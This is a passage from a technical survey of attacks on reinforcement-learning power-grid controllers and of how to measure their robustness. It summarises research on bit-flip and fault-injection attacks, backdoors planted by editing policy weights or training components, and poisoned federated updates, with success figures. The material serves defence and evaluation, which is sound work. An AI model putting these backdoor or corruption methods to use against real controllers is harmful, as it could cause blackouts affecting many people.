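The simplest parameter attack is to replace the whole parameter file. The attacker needs write access to the location from which the controller loads its policy, or control over an earlier step in the file's delivery. They can then install any policy that the software will load, such as one trained to cause blackouts. An older version of the genuine policy could also do harm if the grid has changed since. An engineer who uploads the wrong file by mistake would cause the same problem.

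An attacker may tamper with a model file before the operator receives it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, published in March 2026, examines an agent's software supply chain, from public code and ready-made models to training, packaging and use. One danger is that someone alters a published model and re-uploads it under a deceptively similar name. The paper also points to weaknesses in general software. In 2022 a malicious package called torchtriton reached people who installed test versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and in 2024 a backdoor was found in a widely used compression tool. Neither case involved a reinforcement-learning agent, but developers of such agents use the same kinds of software.

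A file swapped after approval won't match the approved copy, but that comparison reveals nothing if the tampering came first.

### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker can also corrupt the copy of the model's weights in the computer's memory without changing the file. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested this in *Bit-Flip Attack* on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with its weights stored as eight-bit numbers. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than 1%. The attacker needed to know the weights and have some sample images.

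Later work made the attack more selective. In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), flipping an average of about seven bits made a classifier mislabel one chosen image. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.09%, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

These studies were mainly about which bit flips do the most damage. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused flips in the memory of a real graphics processor (GPU) using Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows. They produced only eight flips in the memory they tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

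The attacker in that experiment had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with the attacker's and victim's data in the same section of memory and error correction switched off. Error correction makes the attack harder, but Rakin and colleagues cite earlier work that defeated error correction on ordinary computer memory. An operator has little reason to let strangers run programs on the machine that controls its grid, but someone who trains the agent on rented, shared GPUs is more exposed.

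Results for classifiers may not apply directly to agents. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that earlier bit-flip methods were ineffective against language-model agents, which work in several stages, so it introduces a new attack that takes those stages into account. A grid-control agent also has several parts.

The first research on hardware faults in reinforcement learning was about reliability. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) and *FRL-FI* (2022) simulated accidental faults in navigation agents by flipping random bits. In the earlier study, a few agents performed better when trained with bit flips than without them. These results are useful evidence about accidents, but a deliberate attacker would choose which bits to flip.

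In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (November 2026), Slooff, Etim and colleagues attacked agents running on a small processor by briefly disturbing its power supply or its clock, the signal that times its operations. One agent used a neural network with 340 weights to cross a simulated frozen lake. In the most damaging trials, a single disturbance during a training step turned all 340 weights into NaN ("not a number").

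The researchers also attacked a simulated traffic-light controller that stored its value estimates in a table of 512 entries instead of a neural network. One infinite value in the table raised the accumulated waiting time from about 133 seconds to 19,500, roughly 148 times as long by their calculation. The controller didn't recover during the 100-episode experiment. The damage spread to about 20 entries because the agent was still learning, and Q-learning passes an inflated estimate back to the actions that lead to it.

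When the traffic controller was only choosing actions, the researchers could not reliably change its choice by disturbing the power supply. In one series of tests, 99% to 100% of attempts crashed the device. An operator would notice a crash much sooner than a plausible wrong action. Other signs of these attacks include NaN or infinite values in memory and invalid action numbers.

The attacks require physical access to the device. The researchers' software also sent a signal at the right moment for each disturbance, which an ordinary device would not do. A real attacker would need another way to time the attack and would have to practise on an identical device. A controller in an unmanned substation would be easier to reach than a server in a guarded control room.

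Continued learning can sometimes repair the damage. Slooff and colleagues put single wrong values into simple policies that score actions with weighted sums, then let the policies learn for up to 600 more episodes. The table counts only the changes that affected the policy.

| Policy | Recovered from an ordinary wrong number | Recovered from NaN or infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weights per action, each for one position | 23 of 23 | 2 of 30 |
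| 8 weights per action, shared across positions | 26 of 56 | 4 of 29 |
| 4 weights per action, shared across positions | 35 of 48 | 4 of 25 |

Sharing weights may make recovery harder. If so, neural networks would be especially affected, because they share nearly all their weights across situations. However, the researchers also changed the map and the learning rate between these tests, so they couldn't isolate the cause. A grid-control agent that has finished training cannot recover in this way, so the wrong value remains until someone reloads the policy.

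They also attacked a version of Q-learning designed to cope with uncertainty about its environment, and the faults still corrupted its Q-values. An agent trained to handle noisy measurements or unexpected outages therefore shouldn't be considered resistant to parameter attacks without a separate test.

### Backdoors added through software or after training

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* presents two ways to add a backdoor without access to the developer's training code. Vyas and colleagues tested both on six Atari games.

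Their first attack, TrojanentRL, replaces a software component that stores the agent's recent experience until the agent learns from it. The altered component changes observations and rewards during training. The developer may never inspect it, and any agent trained with it can acquire the backdoor. Retraining with the same component would therefore not remove the backdoor, but the researchers tested defences only against the second attack.

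The second attack, InfrectroRL, changes some of the weights in a trained policy. The altered part of the network is meant to stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input, and then force the attacker's chosen action. The attacker needs no training data and only minutes of computing time, but must be able to alter the policy file before the operator uses it. As with other backdoors, the trigger must also reach the agent later.

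In the table, "clean score" is the backdoored agent's score without the trigger, as a percentage of a normal agent's. "Score lost" is the drop when the trigger appears, and "target action" is how often the agent then takes the action the attacker chose.

| Game | Altered component: clean score | Score lost | Target action | Edited weights: clean score | Score lost | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
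| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Breakout | 98% | 41% | 30% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 90% | 71% | 31% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 78% | 23% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76% | 99% | 97% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 91% | 92% | 100% | 94% | 76% | 100% |

Editing the weights gave the attacker much more reliable control. In three games, the altered component made the agent take the target action less than a third of the time, but it still caused large losses.

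Both attacks sometimes had visible effects in normal play. The edited agents lost 15% of their clean score in Q\*bert and 13% in Seaquest. A developer who knew the original scores might notice this, but a customer who receives only the edited version has nothing to compare it with. According to the researchers' mathematical analysis, the edited policy behaves like the original with a few neurons removed when the trigger is absent. The loss may therefore vary with how much the policy needed those neurons.

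Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. In these tests, the older TrojDRL attack produced the target action only 27% of the time in Breakout, whereas SleeperNets reports 99.8% for its own version of TrojDRL.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), another study of supply-chain backdoors, objects that earlier research often gave attackers so much control over the agent that they would not need a backdoor. This objection is fair for some threat models, since someone who can operate a utility's switches can open a line directly. But a supplier, or an intruder with only an afternoon's access, may be able to alter the policy without being able to operate the switches. A backdoor lets them cause harm later, through a controller that has passed the operator's tests.

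*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) uses a simulated robot that patrols a shop and returns to a charging station. The robot is closer to a grid controller than an Atari game is, because its policy takes a few physical measurements and sends commands to equipment. The policy was trained to imitate a conventional controller, not by reinforcement learning.

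The attacker leaves the original weights alone and adds a second, smaller network with about 4,600 parameters, compared with about 100,000 in the main one. Its output $m$ multiplies the speed of both wheels:

$$\omega' = m\,\omega$$

Normally $m$ is close to 1 and the robot drives as usual. When the robot enters a 20-centimetre square around the charging point, $m$ falls to about 0 in one version of the attack and the robot stops. In the other, $m$ rises to about 10 and the robot suddenly accelerates. The trigger is a place the robot visits anyway, so the attacker needs no access to its sensors.

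Younesi and colleagues describe the attack as dormant outside the square, which their figures support better for the first version than for the second. In the first version, $m$ differed from 1 by an average of 0.011 outside the square. For the second, they report 0.034 as a fraction of the range from 1 to 10, so the average difference was about 0.3, which would make the wheels turn about 30% too fast on average. The error may have been concentrated just outside the square, but a careful test could have found it. Anyone who compared the file's structure with the original design would also see the extra network. The researchers assume that the attacker can get this network into the robot's software.

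### Poisoned updates in shared training

In federated training, a server combines the updates $g_i$ that the $n$ sites send it. With plain averaging, the new parameters are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A dishonest site can send a very large update and outweigh the others, much as the compromised controllers did in the energy-pricing example. Many servers therefore use a median or discard unusual updates, which is called robust aggregation.

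Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) found in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* that an aggregation rule designed for reinforcement learning doesn't always protect a shared policy from malicious participants. Thirty simulated participants, 30% of them malicious, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Without an attack, the shared policy earned the full 500 points. Even with the aggregation rule, a new attack that changed the direction of the combined update reduced the score to 101.4 when the attacker knew the rule and every participant's update. An attacker who knew the rule but only the malicious participants' updates reduced the score to 242.6.

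Fang and colleagues then divided the participants into five groups, trained a separate policy in each and let the five policies vote on every action. This restored the full 500 points. But Zheng and Chen (2026) attacked similar groups of policies in *When to Intervene?* and did substantial damage. They controlled ten of 30 participants, two in every group of six, and didn't need to know the server's aggregation rule or the other participants' updates. The loss in the pole-balancing task ranged from 3 to 111 points, depending on the aggregation rule.

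The two results are consistent. Fang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers at most two malicious participants when there are five groups, even if all five policies agree before the attack. Both experiments had far more malicious participants than that. Voting withstood the attack in the first experiment, but a different attack succeeded in the second. An operator should therefore ask how many malicious participants a guarantee covers, because a defence may work against more in one experiment and fail in another.

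Zheng and Chen also found that an attacker can do more damage by using only some of the malicious participants' recorded experience to build the false updates. In a simulated spacecraft landing, using every recorded step lowered the shared policy's score by 37 points, while using only the roughly 6% of steps where the policy was least certain lowered it by 148. The researchers ran most configurations only three times, though, and in one of them the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one, so small differences between their results mean little.

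An attacker may not have to edit the updates. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) gave a few malicious participants false training data and let them calculate their updates as usual. The attacker knew only these participants' data and the shared policy that the server sends to everyone. The researchers suggest that someone could buy a device that takes part in training and feed its sensors false signals. The site's software and files would then be genuine, and the only sign of the attack might be an unusual update or a worse shared policy.

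Federated training is also the only area with a direct test on simulated grid controllers. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* uses agents that adjust lines, batteries and power exchanges in four connected microgrids, and can disconnect a microgrid to contain an attack. The agents share the part of the network that processes measurements but not the part that chooses actions. A poisoned update could still distort the input to the part that chooses actions. The paper reports that its aggregation method protects the shared training from malicious updates. However, the theoretical guarantee it cites requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious, so with four microgrids it does not cover even one malicious participant.

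### What carries over to a grid agent

No published study appears to have tested an agent that controls a power grid against flipped bits, replaced parameter files or backdoors added after training. Younesi and colleagues cite a backdoor attack on a program that detects false grid measurements. Such an attack could help false data reach an agent, but it wouldn't alter the agent's policy.

Small networks can also be vulnerable to bit flips, which matters because many grid-control policies are probably much smaller than the image classifiers in the bit-flip studies. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, tested a network with only 50,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits. One chosen flip removed about 88% of its accuracy, while one random flip had no measurable effect. With 70 flips, they removed 86% while keeping every weight within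 its original range, so a search for extreme values would not have detected the changes.

A small network may make a backdoor harder to hide, because each neuron the attacker takes over is a larger share of the policy. But even a small network can have neurons that contribute little to its output, and nobody has measured how many such neurons a typical grid-control policy has.

Simulation checks can reject many harmful switches, but they cannot make a damaged policy find a good action. If they reject every proposal, the agent does nothing, which soon failed even on the small grid used by Zetto and colleagues. In the two-line example, the altered weight makes the agent wait, so the checks have no switch to reject.

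NaN values could cause the same silent failure. In Slooff and colleagues' code, an agent whose scores are all NaN picks the first action on its list. If a grid-control agent worked the same way and its first action were "do nothing", it would keep running without an error message and never respond to an overload.

The fixed rules also depend on stored settings. If someone raised an agent's activation threshold from 0.98 to 1.5, the agent wouldn't use its policy until a line was 50% over its limit, even though every weight in the neural network was correct. Testers should therefore check these settings for parameter attacks too.

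A human dispatcher is probably a better safeguard against altered parameters than against false measurements, because a parameter attack on the agent does not affect the dispatcher's own screen or power-flow tools. The dispatcher would still see the overloaded line and could ask why the agent recommended nothing. A backdoor that recommends a plausible switching action is harder to catch in the few minutes available, especially if the action violates only the N-1 rule.

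## Measuring how robust a controller is

To measure a controller's robustness, a tester runs it on a set of simulated scenarios without an attack, then on the same scenarios under each attack, and compares the results. Robustness is how well the controller maintains its performance during an attack, while resilience is how well it recovers after the attack has lowered its performance. The same controller can look almost unaffected or badly damaged depending on the measure used, and a few successful runs are only weak evidence that it is robust.

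### Running the comparison

A scenario is a fixed stretch of simulated time. It sets the demand and generation at every step, the planned maintenance, the starting topology and the seeds of the random-number generators, so that two runs differ only because of the attack. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the scenarios and write down each attack with its perturbation budget, before seeing any results.
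2. Run the complete agent, including its fixed rules and simulation checks, without an attack.
3. Run it on the same scenarios under each attack separately, then under any combinations that the threat model makes plausible.
4. Compare the runs scenario by scenario, and do the same for a controller that does nothing and for a conventional one.

The scenarios must include difficult days, because mild ones can hide a controller's weaknesses. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2021) tested several competition agents on 24 simulated weeks. The grid was less ready for an outage when demand was high, and in several heavily loaded weeks no agent kept it ready for long.

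The description of the competition's opponent also shows how precisely a tester should specify an attack. The opponent cuts one line a day for four hours, starting at a random time. It chooses from ten lines and favours those carrying more than their usual load. Another tester could reproduce the attack from these details, but not from a phrase like "random line outages", which omits the frequency, duration and choice of lines.

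The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of standards on this kind of testing. The draft third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods. It requires testers to examine each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. It also calls for a new assessment when engineers move a network to hardware with different numerical precision. This would apply to a policy whose weights they have compressed to eight-bit numbers.

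### What to compare

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Reward kept | Total reward under attack divided by total reward without it; the rest is the reward lost |
| Survival time | Steps before the grid fails or the scenario ends |
| Changed actions | Steps per 1,000 at which the false observation leads to a different action than the true one |
| Similarity of actions | How much the changed action has in common with the original |
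| Reward per action | Total reward divided by the number of times the agent intervenes |
| Physical violations | How often, and by how much, lines or voltages exceed their limits |
| Recovery time | Steps from the end of the attack until performance is back near its clean level and stays there |

These measures can disagree strongly. Take an invented agent that intervenes 100 times in a 1,000-step scenario, and an attack that makes it much busier:

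| | No attack | Under attack | Under attack as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 50,000 | 46,000 | 92% |
| Survival time (steps) | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Actions | 100 | 230 | 230% |
| Reward per step | 50 | 48.4 | 97% |
| Reward per action | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Under attack, the agent switches equipment about 70 times a day instead of 29, and the grid still fails early. The reward alone makes the attack look minor because the usual formula has no term for switching. A dispatcher who has to approve each action would notice the increase immediately.

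Reward per action can also mislead, because it improves when an attack makes the agent passive. If false readings had hidden the overloads and the agent had intervened only 40 times for the same total reward of 46,000, its reward per action would have risen to 1,150. The measure is also undefined for an agent that never acts. It is useful as a warning sign that an agent has started acting too often, but it is a poor way to rank agents.

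Even the share of reward kept is an unreliable measure, because it depends on where the developers set zero on the reward scale. If they had subtracted 40 from every step's reward, the same two runs would have earned 10,000 and 8,000, and the agent would have kept 80% instead of 92% without behaving any differently. When rewards are negative, a worse result gives a higher percentage. One of Chen and colleagues' controllers fell from −0.13 to −5.91 under attack, which would count as keeping about 4,500% of its reward.

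A scale with fixed reference points avoids this. In the competitions that Omnes and colleagues studied, an immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, completing the scenario scores 80, and low operating costs can raise the score to 100. They ran the same agents in two competitions whose only major difference was that one had the line-cutting opponent.

| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Points lost | Share kept |
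|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 | 86% |
| binbinchen | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 | 82% |
| lujixiang | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 | 61% |
| zenghsh3 | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 | 33% |
| Reconnects lines only | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 | 42% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The simple controller that only reconnects lines lost about half as many points as lujixiang, but it kept a smaller share of its score. Under attack, lujixiang was still the better controller, with four times the score. The controller that does nothing lost no points, partly because the scale defines its score as zero and partly because it ignores its measurements, so false ones can't affect it. A test that measures only the drop in performance would therefore pass a useless controller, so the tester should always publish the clean and attacked results along with the difference.

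Counting changed actions takes some care, because the two runs drift apart. At step 400 the attacked grid may already have a different topology, and a different action there may be entirely correct. The tester should instead feed the policy both observations at the same moment of the attacked run:

$$N = \frac{1000}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_t+\delta_t) \neq \pi(s_t)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree, and $T$ is the number of steps the run lasted. If the policy samples its actions, both calls need the same random seed. The count is not meaningful for forced outages, because a good agent should change its action in response to them.

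Two actions may differ only slightly. If one moves elements 1, 2 and 3 of a substation to the second busbar and the other moves elements 1, 2 and 4, they share two of the four connections that either action changes, so their similarity is 50%. For generators, the difference in megawatts shows how close two actions are. But one misplaced connection can overload a line, so it is worth simulating both actions for one step and comparing the highest line loading each produces.

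Physical violations need both a count and a size. A line at 101% of its limit for ten steps produces ten violations, and a line at 150% for one step produces only one. Adding up the excess,

$$V = \sum_{t}\sum_{e} \max(0,\, \rho_{e,t}-1),$$

gives 0.1 for the first line and 0.5 for the second. These figures belong beside the reward, which ranked Chung and Zhang's two attacks in the opposite order to voltage violations. The microgrid study *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* reports loss of reward, frequency deviation and voltage deviation, along with a composite index of stability. A composite is convenient for a summary, but an operator can't tell from it which limit the controller broke.

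### Three simulated attackers on a 14-bus grid

Tjhay and colleagues built measures like these into a test for agents that relieve congestion. They assess robustness by how stable the agent's actions are and how its reward is affected, and resilience by how it recovers from a fall in performance. Their tests ran for 35 episodes on a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. Three programs, which they call perturbation agents, altered what the controller observed but not the simulated grid.

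The random perturbation agent changes readings arbitrarily, much as faulty equipment would. The gradient-estimating agent queries the policy to find which changes would affect it most. The third agent is itself a reinforcement-learning agent and learns how to do damage by trial and error.

The gradient-estimating agent changed 1.7 of the controller's actions per 1,000 steps, or about one every two days of simulated time. The learned agent changed 53.4 per 1,000 steps, or about one every hour and a half. It also reduced all three of the study's main measures to below 30%, which shows that the controller was not robust to it.

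The learned attacker and the gradient-based one had different budgets, so the roughly 31-fold difference in their measured effect can't be credited to learning alone. The learned agent may also set a reading to zero or to a very large number. If an overloaded line appears to carry nothing, any controller that waits for a high loading will do nothing, and the attacker hardly needs to learn anything to exploit that. The test is still worth running because failed sensors do produce such readings, though a plausibility check is also most likely to reject them. Measuring how much the learning contributes would require running both attackers again with the same budget, with and without the extreme values.

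A controller can be unsafe even if an attack changes few of its actions. Most time steps on a grid are uneventful, and changing one action just as a cascading failure begins can do more harm than changing fifty while the grid is stable.

The recovery figures have a different problem, which affects any study where the grid can fail early. Suppose a strong attack blacks out seven of ten runs, and the other three recover in 10, 20 and 30 steps. A weaker attack blacks out none, and the ten runs take 40 steps on average to recover. If the tester averages only the runs that recovered, the strong attack appears less harmful, with a recovery time of 20 steps. Rates per 1,000 steps can also mislead, because a run that ends early contributes few steps in which to count events. The simplest remedy is to report the share of all runs that recovered within a fixed time, such as 60 steps (five hours), and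 to count every blackout as a failure to recover. That share would be 30% under the strong attack and possibly 100% under the weaker one.

The study came out of AI4REALNET, which has since built a much broader evaluation. According to CORDIS, its protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, and the project covers railways and air traffic as well as power grids. Separate perturbation agents for each field simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the project also measures recovery after a disturbance. The protocol covers technical performance, safety and the balance between people and AI, so testers also record operators' workload and trust in the system. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

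AI4REALNET's *grid2op-scenario* provides a 36-substation power grid and a second version that adds noise to the agent's observations. A grid of this size is a better test than one with 14 substations, although it is still much smaller than a national network. Bessa listed a collaboration with AI-EFFECT, a European testing facility, and further software releases for September 2026 and March 2027.

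With 62 indicators, someone has to decide in advance which ones matter most. If each had a 5% chance of showing a deterioration by accident, about three would do so even if the attack had no effect. Missing a real deterioration is probably the greater risk in practice, since a developer can nearly always find several flattering results among the 62 to put in the summary.

### Measuring how ready the grid is for an outage

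Survival time shows what happened in a particular run, but not how close the grid came to failing.

Omnes and colleagues measured this directly. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines the opponent could attack, and gave the outage a score $S_i$ of 1 if no line became overloaded and 0 otherwise. They then had to combine ten scores into one. A plain average treats all outages alike, and taking the lowest score ignores everything except the worst. Their compromise sorts the scores from worst to best and gives the outage in position $j$ the weight

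$$w_j = \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{j-1}{n-1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of lines. They chose $\lambda$ so that the worst fifth of the outages carries 95% of the total weight.

With ten lines, the worst outage then has about 78% of the weight and the next has 17%. The choice makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Outages that would cause an overload | Plain average | Weighted score | Worst case |
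|---|---|---|---|
| None of ten | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of ten | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| Two of ten | 80% | 5% | 0% |

A grid operator who follows the N-1 rule would call the second row a failure, regardless of the average. The weighted score is still useful for comparing agents that all break the rule sometimes.

The rl_agnet agent scored clearly higher than the others on this measure. Two others that did well in the competition, binbinchen and lujixiang, scored about the same as the baseline that only reconnects lines. Omnes and colleagues think these agents rely on repairing the damage after an outage, which their measure cannot detect because it is taken before the agent responds. A tester therefore needs both this kind of measure and one that includes the agent's response. An agent that only repairs needs enough time and correct measurements right after the outage, when an attacker would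 most want to falsify those measurements.

### What a proof adds

A controller that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Shereen and colleagues found a stronger attack on one controller by training the attacker against a different controller. Formal verification tries to prove that no attack within the budget can succeed.

The second part of the standards series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use such proofs. The tester writes a mathematical model of the system, states the requirement and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

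One requirement the standard defines is stability, the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. The earlier example of an agent that watches two line loadings shows what a proof of stability looks like. It acts when

$$g = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 1.10$$

is positive. At loadings of 0.95 and 0.80, $g$ is 0.15. If an attacker can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$, the most they can take off $g$ is $3\epsilon + 2\epsilon = 5\epsilon$. The agent therefore still acts for every possible attack with $\epsilon$ below 0.03. No amount of testing could establish that, because there are infinitely many false readings in the range. At $\epsilon = 0.06$ the FGSM attack from the earlier example is a counterexample.

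This guarantee is local because it covers one pair of true loadings, whereas a global guarantee covers all permitted inputs. ISO/IEC notes that global requirements are easier to write when each input has a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. Grid measurements also have clear meanings. But a controller that sometimes acts and sometimes waits cannot be stable everywhere, because its response changes at the boundary between the two. With an activation threshold of 0.98, an error of 0.002 can change the response at a loading of 0.981. The tester therefore has to specify the region where the action must not change, such as every state in which a line is more than 5% over its limit.

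Neural networks are harder to verify than a weighted sum. One common approach works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take and passes these ranges on to the next layer. Suppose a network calculates a score as $h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1 = x + 1$ and $h_2 = x$. The score is always 1. If $x$ can be anything from 0 to 2, then $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. The method treats these ranges separately, so it can show only that the score lies between −1 and 3, which doesn't prove that the score is positive. Cutting the range of $x$ into four equal pieces narrows the score to between 0.5 and 1.5 in each piece, which does prove it. But cutting the range of each of 500 measurements into four would produce about $10^{301}$ combinations. Practical verification programs split ranges far more selectively, but size remains the main obstacle, and checks on large networks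 often end without a conclusion.

Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a controller that never acts is perfectly stable. Operators usually care more about reachability, which ISO/IEC defines as whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. A reachability proof has to cover the policy and the grid together over many steps.

Suppose a line's loading rises by at most 0.01 per step while the agent waits, and any action lowers it by at least 0.05. The agent acts when the reading is 0.98 or more, and an attacker can make readings up to 0.03 too low. The agent may then wait as long as the true loading is below 1.01, so the loading could reach just under 1.02 after one more step, but never more. An attacker could still keep the agent waiting while the line sits at 1.005, above its limit of 1, until protection disconnects it. Lowering the activation threshold to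 0.96 prevents this, because the agent then waits only while the true loading is below 0.99, and one more step can't bring the line to its limit.

The guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions, so it no longer applies if another line goes out and the loading jumps by 0.20 in one step. A model of a real transmission grid would need thousands of nodes and the nonlinear power-flow equations, and no published study appears to have verified a topology agent on that scale. Verifying small, critical parts of the system, such as the rule that decides when the policy runs, seems more practical.

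The alternative is to sample many simulated runs. The ISO/IEC draft warns that this may miss some sequences that lead to the forbidden states, because the network and its environment respond nonlinearly, and that the probability of missing them is hard to estimate. It recommends sampling only when the network's output space is small enough and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it.

### Poisoned rewards, backdoors and altered parameters

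The same comparison works for attacks on training, but each data point requires a training run. To measure resistance to reward poisoning, a tester can train agents with, say, 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the rewards corrupted, plot survival time against the share corrupted, and find where performance falls below the pass mark. Training results vary a lot by chance, so each level needs several runs. Five runs at each of the five levels would make 25, or a billion simulated steps for an agent like Zetto and colleagues' AlphaZero agent. The tester also has to fix the size of each false reward and how the attacker chooses which rewards to alter, since corrupting 1% of rewards, carefully chosen, can do more harm than corrupting 20% at random. The tester must then evaluate all the agents on the same clean scenarios, using the correct reward formula.

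The usual measure of a backdoor is how often it produces the target action, but this success rate can exaggerate the effect on a grid agent. If the target action is "do nothing", a clean agent may already choose it in 95% of the same states, so a success rate of 100% would mean that the backdoor changed only 5% of the decisions. The tester should subtract the rate at which a clean agent takes the target action when shown the same trigger, and also record how often the changed decisions lead to an overload or blackout.

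Someone who receives an agent from a supplier can't calculate a backdoor's success rate, because they don't know what the trigger might be. They can plant a backdoor in a copy of the agent and see whether their inspection finds it. This tests the inspection but doesn't show that the supplier's agent is free of backdoors.

To measure robustness to altered parameters, the tester can count how many changes it takes before the agent fails the clean scenarios. A search for the most damaging changes gives an upper limit on the minimum number needed, since a better search might find a smaller set. Random changes show how well the agent would withstand ordinary hardware faults. The two counts can differ greatly, as they did in the bit-flip experiments on image classifiers. Both also depend on the number format used to store the weights, so the tester should use the same format as the installed controller.

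An operator should also test its staff and procedures. In a drill on a test installation, someone could replace the policy file with an altered one without warning the people on duty, then record when they notice and when a verified copy is running again. If staff took six hours to notice and another hour to restore a verified copy, the altered policy would have made 84 decisions, one every five minutes. If nobody noticed before the drill ended, the result should be recorded as "not detected". Leaving it out of the average would make detection look faster than it is, as with recovery times. Under the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation can achieve robustness partly through people, for example by handing control to a human operator when the system detects a disturbance. The test then has to show that the handover happens when it should. False alarms matter too, because staff will soon ignore a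 detector that goes off every day.

### How many scenarios are enough

If an agent fails in a proportion $p$ of scenarios, its chance of getting through ten independent scenarios without a blackout is $(1-p)^{10}$. That chance is about 5% when $p = 26\%$, so ten runs without a blackout rule out only failure rates above roughly 26%, at 95% confidence. If each scenario lasts a week, this result is compatible with a blackout about once a month.

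In general, the highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ successes and no failures is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is more than about 30.

| Independent scenarios without a blackout | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that an agent fails less often than one week in ten years, a tester would need nearly 1,560 simulated weeks without a failure. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not in a trial with human dispatchers.

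The scenarios have to be independent. The 1,000 steps of a single scenario aren't independent trials, because each step depends on the one before. Ten versions of the same January week with slightly different wind aren't independent scenarios either. The scenarios also have to resemble the conditions the agent will meet.

Small tests also make moderate damage hard to measure. In the invented case above, the attack cut survival by 50 steps. If that were the average over 35 paired scenarios, and the differences had a standard deviation of 200 steps, the 95% margin of error would be about 69 steps, so the tester couldn't rule out that the attack had no effect.

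The ISO/IEC draft mentions multi-level splitting, a method that breaks the search for a very rare failure into stages. A tester might first estimate how often a line reaches 90% of its limit, then restart many runs from those states to estimate how often a line reaches 100%, and restart from those states to estimate how often a cascade follows. If each stage has a probability of 10%, the overall probability is 0.1%. With 1,000 runs per stage, the tester sees about 100 events at each stage. Starting all 3,000 runs from the beginning would produce about three cascades, too few for a reliable estimate.

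All these figures apply only to the attack tested. Learning whether a different attack would succeed requires a better attack or a proof.

### Who should set the pass mark

The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to set its own thresholds before the assessment and to justify them by the task, the setting and existing good practice. It does not specify values, which is reasonable for a general standard because a failure rate that is tolerable for a photo classifier would be intolerable for a transmission grid.

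The agent's developers should not set the pass marks, because they know where it is weak and benefit if it passes. The grid operator's security and safety engineers are better placed, because they know how damaging a blackout would be, which attacks are plausible on their network and how much a dispatcher can correct. They should be independent of the team that wants to introduce the agent. Regulators could then check that the marks were set before the results were known and are no weaker than what the operator expects of its conventional tools. Some official guidance relies on self-assessment. For example, the robustness guideline from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, includes a self-assessment questionnaire and an annex of metrics and tests. These can help an organisation prepare, but a controller that could black out a region also needs an outside check. Some operators will have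 legal duties that partly settle how this is done.

A pass mark should state the attack, the scenarios, the permitted failure rate and the confidence level. For example, an operator could require that fewer than 1% of week-long scenarios end in a blackout under each attack in the threat model, at 95% confidence. The controller would then have to complete 299 scenarios without a blackout for each attack, or 473 scenarios if the test allowed one blackout. The operator should also set a minimum for performance without an attack, so that a controller that does nothing cannot pass, and separate limits for overloads and voltage violations.

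The rules also have to cover what happens after a failed test. An agent that fails in 5% of scenarios has a 60% chance of passing a test of ten scenarios. If the supplier may try three times, with new scenarios each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 94%. Every attempt should therefore be recorded.

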